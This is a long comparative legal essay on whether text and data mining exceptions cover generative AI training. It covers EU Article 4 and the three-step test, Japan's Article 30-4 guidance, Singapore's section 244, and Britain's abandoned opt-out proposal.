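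The mathematics does not separate text and data mining from generative AI either. A simple spam filter stores how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. Suppose "prize" makes up 2% of the words in spam and 0.1% of the words in ordinary mail, and half of all mail is spam. A one-word message reading "prize" is then spam with probability 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001), or about 95%. The filter needs the 2% figure to classify the message, and drawing words at random in the stored spam proportions would generate crude spam. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on The IPKat, defends the use of the exceptions with a similar argument. It counts copying as mining when the purpose is to develop an algorithm that "estimates the probability of instances or class labels". That covers language models, which estimate the probability of instances, as well as classifiers, which estimate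 class labels. Lucchi's own introduction describes generative AI as something that "analyses large datasets to identify patterns and produce synthetic outputs", and the first half of that would fit almost any mining project.

Dornis and Stober's point still holds in a different form. The gene program uses word order to work out what a sentence means, then discards it and leaves a list of genes. A language model keeps what it learned from word order and uses it to write. The matter therefore depends on what remains after training and what people do with it. Engineers have to measure whether the weights retain particular sentences or only general patterns of the language. The purpose of the finished product is harder to settle because it can change after the copying. A company could train a model, use it for a year to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and then let it write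 reviews. The copying during training would be the same for both uses. If lawfulness depends on the use, a court has to look into what the developer intended when it made the copies.

Courts can consider what the results of mining will be used for, and they already have to when a British researcher claims a non-commercial purpose. But Article 2(2) of the EU directive does not require this. The contrast between facts and expression explains well why legislators thought mining harmless, but it is less convincing as a reading of the definition they passed.

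### Rosati's narrower point: mining is only part of building a model

Eleonora Rosati's position is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on distinguishing between kinds of algorithm. In *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, Rosati (2025) argues that AI training may include mining but also involves more than mining. The EU exceptions permit only copying and extraction for mining, so a developer needs a separate justification for anything that comes later.

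Applied to the steps of building a chatbot, this criterion gives roughly the following division.

| Step | Inside a mining exception? |
|---|---|
| Crawling and downloading works | Yes, with lawful access and, under Article 4, no opt-out |
| Filtering, removing duplicates, converting formats | Yes; the directive's recitals mention normalisation |
| Splitting the text into tokens | Yes, if the next step is analysis |
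| Adjusting the weights | Disputed |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Disputed, and harder to defend, since the aim is to shape how the chatbot writes |
| Keeping the cleaned works after the mining is over | No, under Article 4(2) |
| Giving others a dataset that contains the works | No |
| Releasing a model that can recite protected passages | No, where the passages count as copies |
| Showing users protected passages in answers | No |

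Rosati argues that the Hamburg Regional Court "unduly conflated" mining with training in the LAION case. She also sees a loophole in Article 3, the research exception, which has no opt-out. The directive lets research organisations work with companies, so a commercial developer could try to use a university to mine works whose owners have opted out under Article 4.

If adjusting a model's weights is not mining, it is unclear whether the exception covers the copies the developer made beforehand. Article 4 covers copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining". A court that looks at the immediate purpose of each copy would find that the developer crawled and filtered lawfully and infringed only when it loaded the files for the training run. If the court looks instead at the final purpose, it would find that the exception did not cover even the first download. The two purposes were easy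 to separate in the LAION case, but they will be harder to separate when one company does both the filtering and the training.

For a chatbot developer, Rosati's view has nearly the same result as Dornis and Stober's, because under both the company needs a licence before it trains. Rosati's view is less restrictive for everyone else. An association like LAION could still check pictures against descriptions, and a university could still map the contents of the web.

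In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, the German collecting society for music, over song lyrics. The think tank Open Future disputes the claim that the judgment excludes training from the exceptions. According to its *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the court confirmed that the exceptions apply to training so long as the model does not memorise the works. On that reading, training would be lawful for most of a collection but unlawful for the works the model can recite, and the developer would learn which works those were only after training had finished.

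The older exception for temporary copies helps developers little with the disputed steps. Rosati reports general agreement that it hardly fits training, partly because it covers only copies with no independent economic significance. *Legal limitations and justifications in the training and deployment of generative AI* (2025), an article in the TalTech Journal of European Studies, rejects it for the further reason that training, unlike traditional mining, exploits the works comprehensively.

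### The three-step test

Opponents of the broad reading have another argument that applies even if all of training counts as mining. The directive subjects its mining exceptions to the three-step test, so a developer could satisfy every condition in Article 4 and still lose. Negotiators wrote the test into the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, in Stockholm in 1967, and it now binds every member of the World Trade Organization. The Kluwer Copyright Blog post *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* calls the test "the ceiling above every national legislature's head" and criticizes writers on generative AI for treating it as an afterthought.

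The three conditions are cumulative, and a court considers them in order. Rosati relies on a WTO panel report from 2000 for this point in the IPKat post that makes the fullest case against generative training under the test. The panel was judging an American law that let bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying for it.

Some lawyers doubt that courts should apply the test. Octavio Espinosa argued in a comment on a blog post that a legislature satisfies the treaties by checking an exception against the test when passing it, and that nobody should reopen the question each time a defendant relies on the exception. The treaties may allow this, but EU law does not seem to. Under Article 5(5) of the 2001 directive, to which the 2019 directive refers, the exceptions "shall only be applied" in cases that pass the test. In *ACI Adam* (2014), a Dutch case about copying for private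 use, the EU court explained that the test operates when someone applies an exception and does not change the exception's substantive content. A judge can therefore use the test to refuse the exception in a given situation, but it is poorly suited to rewriting the definition of mining.

#### Certain special cases

The WTO panel found that the American exemption for businesses was not a special case, because a substantial majority of bars and restaurants and close to half of shops could use it. Rosati similarly objects that an exception for all unlicensed training would go well beyond "certain special cases". Article 4 is open to many people, since it does not limit who may mine or why.

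But that objection is too broad. If the number of users decides the point, Article 4 also fails for spam filters and market research, and the legislature passed an exception that no company could ever use. The better reply is that the article defines a particular activity and attaches conditions to it. The objection also addresses a broader claim than most defenders of Article 4 make. Few of them think it covers a chatbot's answers, which leaves only copying for one technical process.

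#### No conflict with normal exploitation

Critics of generative training rely mostly on this point. They allege that the chatbot's output competes with the works and, as a separate harm, that owners lose the fees they could have charged for training.

The first takes its name, "market dilution", from an American judgment, *Kadrey v Meta* (2025). Judge Chhabria reasoned that a model can flood a market with competing text even if it copies nobody's sentences, and that this will often make unlicensed training unlawful. Meta still won, because the writers who sued brought no real evidence of dilution. Rosati adopts the reasoning and combines it with the WTO panel's account of normal exploitation, under which an exempted use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes economically, even potentially, with the uses that owners normally charge for.

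The main reply is *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* (2025), by the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, who notes that Article 5(5) refers to a normal exploitation of "the work", in the singular. A model that writes in an author's style or on an author's subject competes at the level of ideas and styles, which no author owns. Authors cannot normally exploit something they have no right to control, so losing that market is not a conflict in the legal sense. If the model reproduces an author's sentences, the author can sue over the output directly and does not need the Article 5(5) test.

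To support the reply, suppose a novelist sells 10,000 copies of a romance a year until machine-written romances take 2,000 of those sales. If the developer had left that novel out of the training set, the model would write romances just as well and the novelist would still lose the 2,000 sales, so copying the novel did not cause the loss in any useful sense. The same is true of every other romance in the collection, yet if the developer had left out all of them, the model might have been unable to write romances at all. Harm to the group may therefore be real but impossible to trace to the copying of any one work, and a condition about "the work" has no good way to handle such harm.

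Tools that don't generate text can also compete with the owners of the works they were trained on. Rosati cites with approval the first American ruling on unlicensed AI training, in which the start-up Ross lost to Thomson Reuters. Ross had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The appeal court upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross aspired to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross's tool retrieved judgments and did not compose text, so the product most clearly held to be a harmful competitor so far was an analytical one, on the mining side of Dornis and Stober's line.

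Lost licence fees make a better argument than dilution, because a novelist's lost fee results from the copying of that novel. These fees also fall within the reproduction right, so Senftleben's point about styles does not apply to them. But the argument is circular, because every exception costs the owner the fee the user would otherwise have paid. If that were enough for a conflict with normal exploitation, no exception would be allowed. The WTO panel accepted that not every commercial use under an exception creates such a conflict.

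To avoid a circular argument, a critic has to show that selling training licences is already a normal way of earning money from works, or is about to become one. Rosati's post lists agreements between OpenAI or Microsoft and publishers including Axel Springer and the Financial Times, and a music generator that ElevenLabs launched in partnership with the rights companies Merlin and Kobalt. Collecting societies such as Britain's CLA and Sweden's STIM have begun to offer collective licences. This is a real market, but it is harder to tell how much of it exists because of the reproduction right, since a company may pay a news publisher for fresh articles, for permission to display them, or to avoid an unpredictable lawsuit.

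Article 4 also lets an owner who wants to sell training licences opt out, so that the exception no longer stands in the way of a sale. Rosati herself reads recital 18 as meaning that the new exception should not unduly affect licensing opportunities. The conflict with licensing is therefore small if opting out works in practice, but large if developers miss or ignore reservations or find the same article on another site.

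Senftleben also objects to the consequences of finding that generative training conflicts with normal exploitation. The exception would then be unavailable altogether, and no payment could restore it. Developers would sign licences with a few large owners, train on their works and on free material, and still produce output that competes with every author, including those outside the deals, who would receive nothing.

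#### No unreasonable prejudice

Payment matters only at the last condition. The Stockholm conference gave the example of companies that make a rather large number of photocopies for their own use, where the harm to authors may still be reasonable if the companies pay equitable remuneration. Building on this, Senftleben argues that free training may well be "parasitic" and cause unreasonable prejudice, even where the output imitates only style. In his view, a levy or statutory licence paid through collecting societies would reduce the harm to a permissible level. It would also make machine-written text more expensive, which helps human authors compete.

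Rosati argues that paying owners is not enough, because copyright gives them the right to refuse use of their work. She also doubts that a right to payment alone would give them enough bargaining power to obtain a decent amount. The Article 4 opt-out weakens her first objection, since owners who use it keep a right to refuse.

Article 4 provides for no payment, which I think would be the strongest legal argument against free generative training if a court could act on it.

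 A judge who found the prejudice unreasonable could refuse the exception but could not invent a levy, so Senftleben's solution needs a legislature.

#### The Advocate General's reply

Szpunar finds that training meets each of the three conditions, so the test does not require a different interpretation of the mining exception. The case file cites Rosati's research, according to Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026), so the participants would have known of the objections.

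The conditions he attaches to training make his conclusion easier to defend. The ban on pirate sources fits *ACI Adam*, where the EU court refused to extend the private-copying exception to copies from unlawful sources because doing so would reduce lawful sales. The duty to respect opt-outs lets owners who want to license their works still do so. Cornelißen reports that he accepts robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, as a valid way to opt out. He would even accept a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. He suggests that owners use the summary of training data required by the AI Act to check whether developers comply.

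His introduction suggests why dilution did not persuade him. He acknowledges that generative AI raises fundamental questions for industries and people who make a living from creative work, but adds that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI. A lawyer who holds that view will hesitate to use a copyright test against competition from non-infringing text.

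Schrepel writes that the opinion's central premise about the market is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. The opt-out condition depends on this premise, and he asks whether the weaker side can effectively refuse. An opt-out protects a licensing market only if developers would rather pay than go without. If a small publisher opts out and a developer trains on its rivals' articles instead, the publisher keeps control of its own articles but sells no licences. This weakens the claim that opting out makes up for the harm, though it does not show that training conflicts with normal exploitation, since the publisher might have had nothing to sell in the first place.

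### Not covered, or covered and wrongly so

Critics of generative training often conflate the claim that the text of the exception does not cover it with the claim that the text covers it but should not. Dornis and Stober make the first claim. Senftleben comes close to the second, since he thinks the EU legislature clearly assumed that the exceptions apply to generative training, and he wants payment added.

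If Article 4 never covered training, developers who copied protected works in the EU without a licence infringed copyright, and owners can sue over past copying without waiting for a new law. Universities that relied on Article 3 to train language models would be liable too. If Article 4 covers training but should not, past training that met its conditions stays lawful, and only a legislature can change the rule for the future.

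Lucchi's study moves between the claim about the text and the claim about policy. Its abstract describes a "legal mismatch" between training practices and the current exceptions, which sounds like the first claim, but its remedies fit the second. Lucchi proposes to recalibrate Article 4, move towards prior authorisation by default and create a statutory right to payment, and describes the result as "reintroducing a permission-based approach". If the law still required permission, there would be no need to reintroduce it. And if training already infringes, a statutory payment could leave owners worse off, because they can claim damages for infringement and forbid the use.

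The three-step test encourages confusion between what the law ought to allow and what it does allow, because it lets a judge refuse an exception on account of the harm it does. The judge can only grant or refuse the exception, but the ground for refusal affects what a legislature can do afterwards. If the judge ruled that generative training unreasonably prejudices owners, a legislature could still permit training in return for payment. On Senftleben's account, a ruling that training conflicts with normal exploitation would rule out even a paid exception, so authors without a licensing deal would receive no levy payments despite winning the case.

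## The view that guidance can narrow the old text: Japan and Singapore

Governments can also adjust an exception by publishing their own interpretation of it. Japan and Singapore passed their text and data mining exceptions before chatbots became popular, and both have so far kept the wording and issued guidance on the exceptions' scope. This lets companies keep training models while the guidance rules out some harmful uses.

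Japanese officials and their advisers have interpreted their country's exception as excluding several kinds of training. Singapore's officials interpret theirs as covering generative training in general, and look for limits in how developers obtain works and what the finished models produce.

### Japan's General Understanding

In 2023 the Japanese government's intellectual property programme called for guidance on the proviso in Article 30-4, which withdraws the exception where a use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024, and received 24,938 public comments, 73 of them from organisations. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the aim was to answer people's concerns before there was a body of court rulings.

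The result was the Council for Cultural Affairs' *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* of 15 March 2024, known in English as the General Understanding on AI and Copyright. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a Waseda University professor who sat on the subcommittee, goes through its reasoning in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*.

Article 30-4 depends on whether the user intends anyone to enjoy the work. A short guide by AXIES, an association of Japanese universities, defines enjoyment as getting intellectual or mental satisfaction from seeing or hearing a work. Reading a novel counts as enjoyment, but running a program to count its adjectives does not.

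But a developer may copy drawings both to analyse them statistically and to show customers parts of them in the model's output. The subcommittee concluded that Article 30-4 does not apply if enjoyment is also a purpose of the copying. The developer then needs another exception or a licence, even for the copies it makes while collecting and preparing the data.

The subcommittee's main example is further training of an existing model with the intention that it will output original expression from the training works. One method is deliberate overtraining, in which engineers train the model repeatedly on a small set of works until it reproduces them. The subcommittee added that further training on a small amount of data can sometimes fall outside the exception even without that intention.

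A court would have to infer the developer's purpose from evidence, most obviously the model's output. The subcommittee wrote that outputs resembling the training works do not ordinarily prove that the developer wanted them, though they can count as one factor if they occur "remarkably frequently". An earlier draft lacked the word "remarkably", and Ueno objected that companies might think they had to prevent even frequent resemblance to keep the exception.

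Some Japanese lawyers reject the idea of coexisting purposes. Article 30-4 lists data analysis as an example of use without enjoyment, so in their view all data analysis must qualify. The lawyer Matsushita (2025) argues in *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について* ("On the Application of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning") that no human perceives the works while a machine learns from them, so nobody can have a purpose of enjoyment at that stage, even if the developer wants expressive output. On this account, copyright owners lose nothing, because they can sue when a model produces something similar to their work.

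Article 47-5 of the Act supports the subcommittee's reading. It lets certain search and analysis services show small portions of works along with their results, and make the copies they need to prepare for this. A plagiarism checker, for instance, can display the matching sentences from an older article. If Article 30-4 already covered copying meant to lead to such output, the conditions in Article 47-5 would be hard to explain.

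A company that loads articles into a retrieval-augmented generation system so that its answers will reproduce their expression has a purpose of enjoyment and cannot rely on Article 30-4. It may still rely on Article 47-5 if the reproduced part is minor and incidental to the answer. A service that recommends a medical treatment and shows two lines from the supporting case report would probably meet those conditions, but a service that printed the whole report would not.

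### Which harms the proviso covers

Even when a developer has no purpose of enjoyment, the proviso can make the exception unavailable. The subcommittee argued longest about models trained on a single creator, such as a film studio or a comic artist, that then produce many pictures in the same style. The prevailing view was that this does not cause unreasonable harm under copyright law, as long as the pictures share only style and ideas with the originals. "A certain number" of members thought it could. According to Ueno, this is the only place where the main text records the opinion of a cautious minority. Elsewhere, such opinions went into footnotes.

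The minority argued that the proviso protects the owner's "interests", which need not be the same as losses from infringement. This argument has some merit, since infringing pictures are already unlawful and a proviso limited to them would achieve little. Ueno answers with a comparison to software. Nobody disputes that Article 30-4 lets a company copy a program to find out how it works. If the company then writes a rival program using the same unprotected algorithms, the first owner loses money, yet few would say that this loss makes studying the program unlawful. Senftleben's reply to the market dilution argument in Europe rests on the same point, that authors do not own styles.

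No one disputed that the proviso protects databases sold in a form ready for analysis, but the subcommittee had to work out how far that protection extends. Its example is a website that shows articles to readers and also sells them to developers through an API, an interface that lets programs fetch the articles in an orderly form. A developer may lose the exception if it avoids the fee by copying articles from the website and thereby copies the database's original expression.

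The same can apply before the owner starts selling. If a website blocks copying for AI training, and its past licensing deals suggest that it plans to sell a database, a developer who gets round the block and collects articles in bulk may be damaging a future market. This gives Japanese publishers a partial substitute for the EU's opt-out, but only if they sell data or are about to, and it protects the database but not the individual articles in it. Ueno pressed for wording that makes this last point explicit.

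### Three training runs under the Japanese test

Suppose a company copies two billion web pages to train a general chatbot. It wants the model to learn how people write and what they write about, not to recite the pages. Article 30-4 covers the copying. The subcommittee's approach gives a court no reason to infer a different purpose if the model recites a passage once in ten thousand answers, but a court might infer one if it did so in every fifth answer. The subcommittee set no figure. A blogger whose site forbids AI training has no opt-out to rely on, and it is disputed in Japan whether the site's terms of use can bind the company as a contract. Chambers and Partners' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* calls this the "override problem".

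A start-up might download eighty drawings from an illustrator's website and use them to further train an existing image model. If it plans to sell a tool that draws her best-known character, it is copying the drawings so that customers can look at her creative expression. The exception then does not apply, and the start-up needed her permission before downloading any of them.

If the start-up wants only her pale colours and loose brushwork, the training would be allowed under the prevailing view, although she may lose commissions to the tool. The minority would consider those lost commissions under the proviso. In practice the two aims are hard to separate, because forty of the eighty drawings may show the fox. *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, a one-page summary in Japanese, warns that a developer who tunes a model only on one creator's works may count as having the purpose of enjoying the creative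 expression those works share. A court would probably look at the start-up's advertising and internal messages. It could also have two hundred pictures generated with the model and check how many show the fox.

In the last example, a publisher sells a database of 400,000 news articles, selected and labelled for AI training. A developer who buys a licence does not need an exception, and its use of the database is governed by the contract. If a developer copies the database without paying, the copying falls under the proviso and infringes the publisher's copyright in the database.

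The difficult case is a developer who copies 380,000 of the same articles from the publisher's free website without using the database. On the subcommittee's approach, this may amount to copying the database if the copied set reproduces the creative choices made in selecting the articles. A random set of 4,000 articles probably would not reproduce them. The publisher also has to show that its database involves such choices and is organised for analysis. Ueno thinks offering a standard article database under a mining licence is not enough on its own. Even if the publisher wins on all these points, its claim covers only the database, so a journalist who owns the copyright in one of the articles gets nothing from it.

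The test works best at the extremes, where the general chatbot passes and the fox tool fails. Between them, the result depends on intentions that only the developer knows, or on how much original selection a news archive contains.

### What force the Japanese document has

The Council for Cultural Affairs states on the first page of the General Understanding that the document is not legally binding and gives no definitive legal assessment of any existing AI system. The Council expects to review the text as rulings accumulate and technology develops. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which runs the copyright system, called the document a refinement of how to interpret the existing law, according to SOFTIC (2024), a Japanese centre for software information. Companies that follow it are therefore relying on a prediction of how courts will rule, and courts may rule differently.

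Some critics thought the subcommittee predicted too much. *「AIと著作権に関する考え方について（素案）」に対する意見* (2024), a comment on the draft, asked the subcommittee to state clearly that its text is not an officially approved interpretation. The comment argued that questions about a flexible provision like Article 30-4 belong to judges deciding real disputes, and that the draft went too far into hypothetical cases. It gave the example of the draft's inference that a website that blocks crawlers may be planning to sell a database.

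Simplifying the General Understanding for the public has caused problems too. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス* (July 2024) turned it into practical steps for developers, users and creators. Ueno points to a passage telling creators that they can lawfully prevent unauthorised training if a collection containing their work is on sale as a training database. He objects that under the General Understanding creators could not stop training on their own works this way, because only the copyright in the database is protected.

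Chambers's 2026 guide still describes the Japanese system as one in which agencies publish guidance within existing law and courts settle disputes.

### Singapore's reading of section 244

The Singapore government gave its fullest account of the exception in August 2026, in the Ministry of Law's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime*. The ministry answered two doubts about whether the exception covers generative AI. The first was that the exception is older than the generative AI boom, so Parliament cannot have meant it to apply. The ministry replied that the exception is technology-neutral and that courts read statutes in the light of later technology, even technology that nobody could have foreseen.

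The other doubt came from the condition that a developer may use its copies for computational data analysis and "no other purpose". Some lawyers thought that a company training a chatbot also uses the copies to generate text. The ministry answers that the condition concerns the training phase, when works serve as examples that improve a program. The exception does not cover what people later do with the finished model, so if a chatbot gives a user a page of somebody's novel, the developer cannot defend the output with section 244. IPOS gives the public the same rule in its explainer *How does Singapore law treat AI-generated content that may infringe copyright*.

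In Japan, the start-up therefore needs a licence to train the fox tool, because it plans to reproduce the character. In Singapore, the training would probably be lawful if the start-up had lawful access to the drawings, and the illustrator would have to wait until the tool drew the fox before bringing a claim.

The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) supports the government's reading. A minister told Parliament in 2021 that computational data analysis makes no use of a work's expressive nature, but the academy, a body for the country's legal profession, found no such limit in the statute. It added that a program can hardly learn from word order and word choice without using the means by which authors express themselves. Under Singapore's case law, judges may not use a speech in Parliament to depart from clear wording. If the academy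 is right, Singapore's officials could not narrow their exception in the Japanese way, because the text contains no enjoyment test or harm proviso for them to interpret.

#### Contracts that forbid mining

Under section 187, a contract term has no force so far as it rules out or limits use of the exception, whether directly or indirectly. A database owner who allows only non-commercial analysis has restricted it directly, according to the academy, and a term requiring written permission for every copy may restrict it indirectly. Section 188 also makes a choice of foreign law void when its purpose is to avoid this rule. The minister justified the rule in 2021 by saying that the exception could become almost worthless if contracts could modify it. The ministry adds that gaps in the data make an analysis less useful and may bias it.

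Owners may still control access, for instance with a paywall, but online, a rule about access often restricts copying too. Suppose a website's terms forbid automated tools that overload its servers, and a developer's crawler causes an outage while collecting articles for training. This ban protects the servers, but it also restricts copying for analysis, and it is unclear whether section 187 makes it void.

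A related problem is whether breaking a valid contract makes access unlawful. One of the statute's illustrations treats access as unlawful when it breaches a database's terms of use. The academy points out that Singapore courts do not let an illustration change the scope of a section, and that breaking a contract is a private wrong which the law does not prohibit as such. It therefore proposes that Parliament put the rule into the section itself. The ministry thinks treating only crimes as unlawful would substantially weaken the safeguard.

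A robots.txt file has no legal force in Singapore, and the academy advised against giving it any. If an owner wrote the same refusal into a contract, the term would be void, so it would be strange for Parliament to enforce the refusal in a robots.txt file.

#### Pirated copies

Singapore is stricter than Japan about where the works come from, because a developer who knowingly copies from an infringing source generally loses the exception. A company that downloads a well-known pirate library would lose it, but one whose crawler picks up a pirated chapter on an ordinary blog would probably keep it. The one-page Japanese summary says only that knowingly training on pirated copies makes a court more likely to hold the business responsible for infringement.

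### The consultation of August 2026

The ministry and IPOS asked the public for views between 26 August and 22 October 2026. They acknowledge that the technology has changed a great deal since Parliament passed the exception in 2021, from tools that predicted, classified and recognised patterns to systems that write text, make images and video, and carry out tasks in several steps. The output increasingly stands on its own and can replace existing works. The ministry therefore concludes that the policy questions now extend beyond training to the output and who is responsible for it, but it does not conclude that the exception should stop covering training.

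The consultation is therefore about adjustments. The ministry asks whether the exception is clear enough and, if not, what statements or illustrations Parliament should add. On contracts and lawful access, it asks whether to leave the matter to the courts, amend the law, or issue non-binding guidance. It wants technical signals such as robots.txt to stay voluntary, arguing that technology changes faster than legislation, and asks how the government could encourage developers to respect them. It also asks how far developers, companies that deploy models, and users should each be liable for infringing output.

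The academy had already proposed a second amendment, which would let a developer give its copies to a contractor to analyze. The present limits on sharing copies make it unclear whether a company can fully outsource a training run.

Some people in Singapore want more than adjustments. An opposition speech in Parliament in March 2025, published as the Leader of the Opposition's *Safeguarding IP Rights of Creatives* (2025), suggested duties like those in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to summarise the content they train on. A Singaporean artist could learn from such a summary whether a company had used her work, but the country's exception does not let her opt out.

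The government does not seem to have published any outcome by early December 2026.

### Guidance does not bind the courts

One objection to this approach is that judges can ignore the guidance. Matsushita's paper shows that a Japanese company sued over a tuned model would have reasonable arguments against the General Understanding, and an artist objecting to an imitation of her style could cite the minority on the subcommittee. Singapore's courts had not ruled on generative AI and copyright by the end of May 2025, according to Shook Lin & Bok's *Singapore's Creative Industry grapples with GenAI* (2025).

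Defenders of the guidance can reply that companies need something to plan by until courts rule. A general chatbot passes the Japanese test on nearly any reading, and a tool built to copy one artist's drawings fails it on most, so the guidance settles many everyday cases without a lawsuit. The subcommittee can also revise its text faster than a parliament can amend a statute. In Singapore, courts may rarely get to rule on the question, since the ministry notes that there is little copyright litigation and that parties can settle out of court.

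I find this reply convincing for ordinary cases and much less so for contested ones. Where the subcommittee agreed, a court would probably have reached the same result without the document. Where its members disagreed, as on style, the document records the disagreement but does little to settle it for artists or developers. A court is less likely to reject Singapore's guidance because it stays close to the statute's wording, but for the same reason it offers creators little beyond what the statute already gives them.

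### What rightholders have left to bargain with

Owners object more to the breadth of the texts than to the status of the guidance, since an owner who cannot refuse a use has little to sell. The American trade association SIIA (2024) argued that data owners have "limited tools to control their information" because of Singapore's exception, its bar on contract terms, and a computer misuse law that SIIA understands not to cover breaches of terms of service. Stephens, in *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, similarly complains that the law stops owners from using contracts to prevent AI developers from taking their content without a licence.

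The ministry replies that owners can put works behind paywalls and passwords and charge developers for access. It regards private licences as a complement to the exception. A licence can offer things the exception does not, such as clean and up-to-date files or permission to show passages to users. In Japan, 43 organisations of creators, media companies and AI businesses have joined a network that had met six times when the Japan Copyright Office described it in 2025. A Japanese clearing house for academic works has also begun to license AI-related uses.

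Japanese copyright owners also have a stronger position when they sue over output. They must prove that the output is similar to their work and depends on it. The subcommittee presumes dependence if the developer trained the model on the work, even if the user had never heard of it. A developer may be able to rebut this by showing that technical safeguards keep the work's expression out of the output. Developers therefore have a reason to install filters or buy licences even when their training was lawful.

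These replies work well for a publisher with a subscription archive, but much less well for the illustrator with the fox, who has to show her drawings openly to find customers. She would lose her audience if she put them behind a paywall, but if she leaves them on her website, a developer in either country can train a general model on them. In the EU she could at least reserve her rights in a machine-readable form. In Japan and Singapore she has a claim if the model draws her fox, and in Japan she also has one if somebody trained it for that purpose, but she cannot refuse other training on her drawings.

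## The view that legislatures should decide again

If a statute gives illustrators neither a right to refuse training nor a fee for it, an agency or judge interpreting the statute cannot add either. Some politicians, lawyers and companies therefore want parliaments to vote on generative training itself. They can want this whatever they think the existing laws mean. For example, someone who accepts Szpunar's view that Article 4 of the EU directive covers training may still think that legislators should either adopt that result openly or change it.

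Supporters of this view mainly argue that the stakes have changed. In 2019 the EU's legislators saw no need to compensate owners for research mining, but the trade-off is different for a chatbot that can substitute for a newspaper. Novelists and illustrators also had less reason than scientific publishers to follow a debate about text mining. And a parliament can do things that a court cannot, such as setting a payment, requiring developers to disclose what they copied, or changing the rule for future training only.

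### What a new vote could decide

People who want legislatures to vote again disagree about whether copyright owners should be able to refuse the use of their work and whether anyone should pay for it. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records most of the positions. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, asked for a broad exception without an opt-out. Most creative organisations wanted developers to need a licence in every case. A smaller group, including a copyright research centre at Bournemouth University, would let developers train without permission but charge them a levy.

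| Model | Can the owner refuse? | Does the owner get paid? | Where governments have adopted or considered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad exception | Only by blocking access | No | Singapore's present law; Britain's plan of 2022 |
| Exception with an opt-out | Yes, by reserving rights | Only if a developer then buys a licence | EU, Article 4; Britain's proposal of December 2024; options leaked in Australia in 2026 |
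| Licence required | Yes | Yes, at a negotiated price | Britain's and Australia's present law on commercial training |
| Statutory licence | No | Yes, under a scheme the state sets up | India's proposal of December 2025 |

In theory, the illustrator with the fox does best where developers need a licence, but a company that trains a general model has little reason to negotiate with one person over eighty drawings and can leave them out. A statutory licence would pay her something without negotiation, though she could not refuse to let developers use her drawings.

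### Britain

Britain had to face the question openly because its 2014 exception, section 29A, covers only non-commercial research, and Britain has no fair use defence. Officials in Tokyo and Singapore could tell companies that existing law already permitted training, at least within limits, but British officials could not say this to a company training a model to sell. A government that wanted such training to happen in Britain without licences therefore had to propose a new exception, which copyright owners could then oppose. Existing law also determines who has to persuade the legislature. In Britain developers want the law changed, while in the EU it is mostly owners who do.

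In June 2022 the government announced a plan for an exception that would allow mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. Owners could not have opted out, though they could still have charged for access to their works. Creative businesses objected, and in February 2023 a minister told MPs that the plan would not go ahead. Even this plan predated ChatGPT, which came out between the announcement and the withdrawal. The government then asked developers and owners to agree on a voluntary code, and a year later it conceded that they could not.

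The next attempt was a consultation that opened on 17 December 2024 with four options: keep the existing law, require licences in all cases, introduce a broad exception, or introduce an exception with an opt-out and transparency measures. The government preferred the last, which resembled Article 4 of the EU directive. Of the 11,520 people and organisations that responded, 81% chose licences in all cases, 10% the existing law, 3% the government's preferred option and even fewer the broad exception. These figures reflect campaigning as much as opinion, because many respondents sent template letters circulated by campaign groups.

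Several large developers disliked the opt-out too, which is harder to explain away. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual creators, thought it would be impossible to opt out large volumes of works, whereas the developers thought owners might find opting out so easy that the exception would achieve little. Officials considered both possibilities but found no good way to forecast which would happen. If most owners opted out, developers would still need licences for nearly everything valuable, much as they do now. If few managed to, the exception would work like the broad one that creators liked even less.

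#### The reporting duty and what followed it

During the government's consultation, Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with other matters. Members of the House of Lords tried to amend it so that copyright owners would be told about the use of their works in training. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the amendments failed, but to get the bill passed the government promised a report and an economic impact assessment within nine months. Those promises became sections 135 and 136 of the Act, which Parliament passed on 19 June 2025. The sections required ministers to present evidence on transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement, but not to introduce a bill.

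Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026, as the nine months ran out, and abandoned the opt-out. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), they announced that the UK government "no longer has a preferred option". They cited opposition to the opt-out and thin evidence. Nobody could say how much investment a British exception would attract, because developers choose where to train partly by the price of electricity and the supply of computing power, and because American courts may yet narrow or confirm fair use.

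The statement promised a consultation on digital replicas (imitations of a person's voice or face), a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, a review of the tools that let creators control their works online, and a working group on small creative organisations. None of these would change an exception. In May, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the government told a Lords committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright law. In August it replied to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition with more than 10,000 signatures that called for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. The government did not rule out such a duty, but said it would not change copyright law unless ministers were confident that the change was workable.

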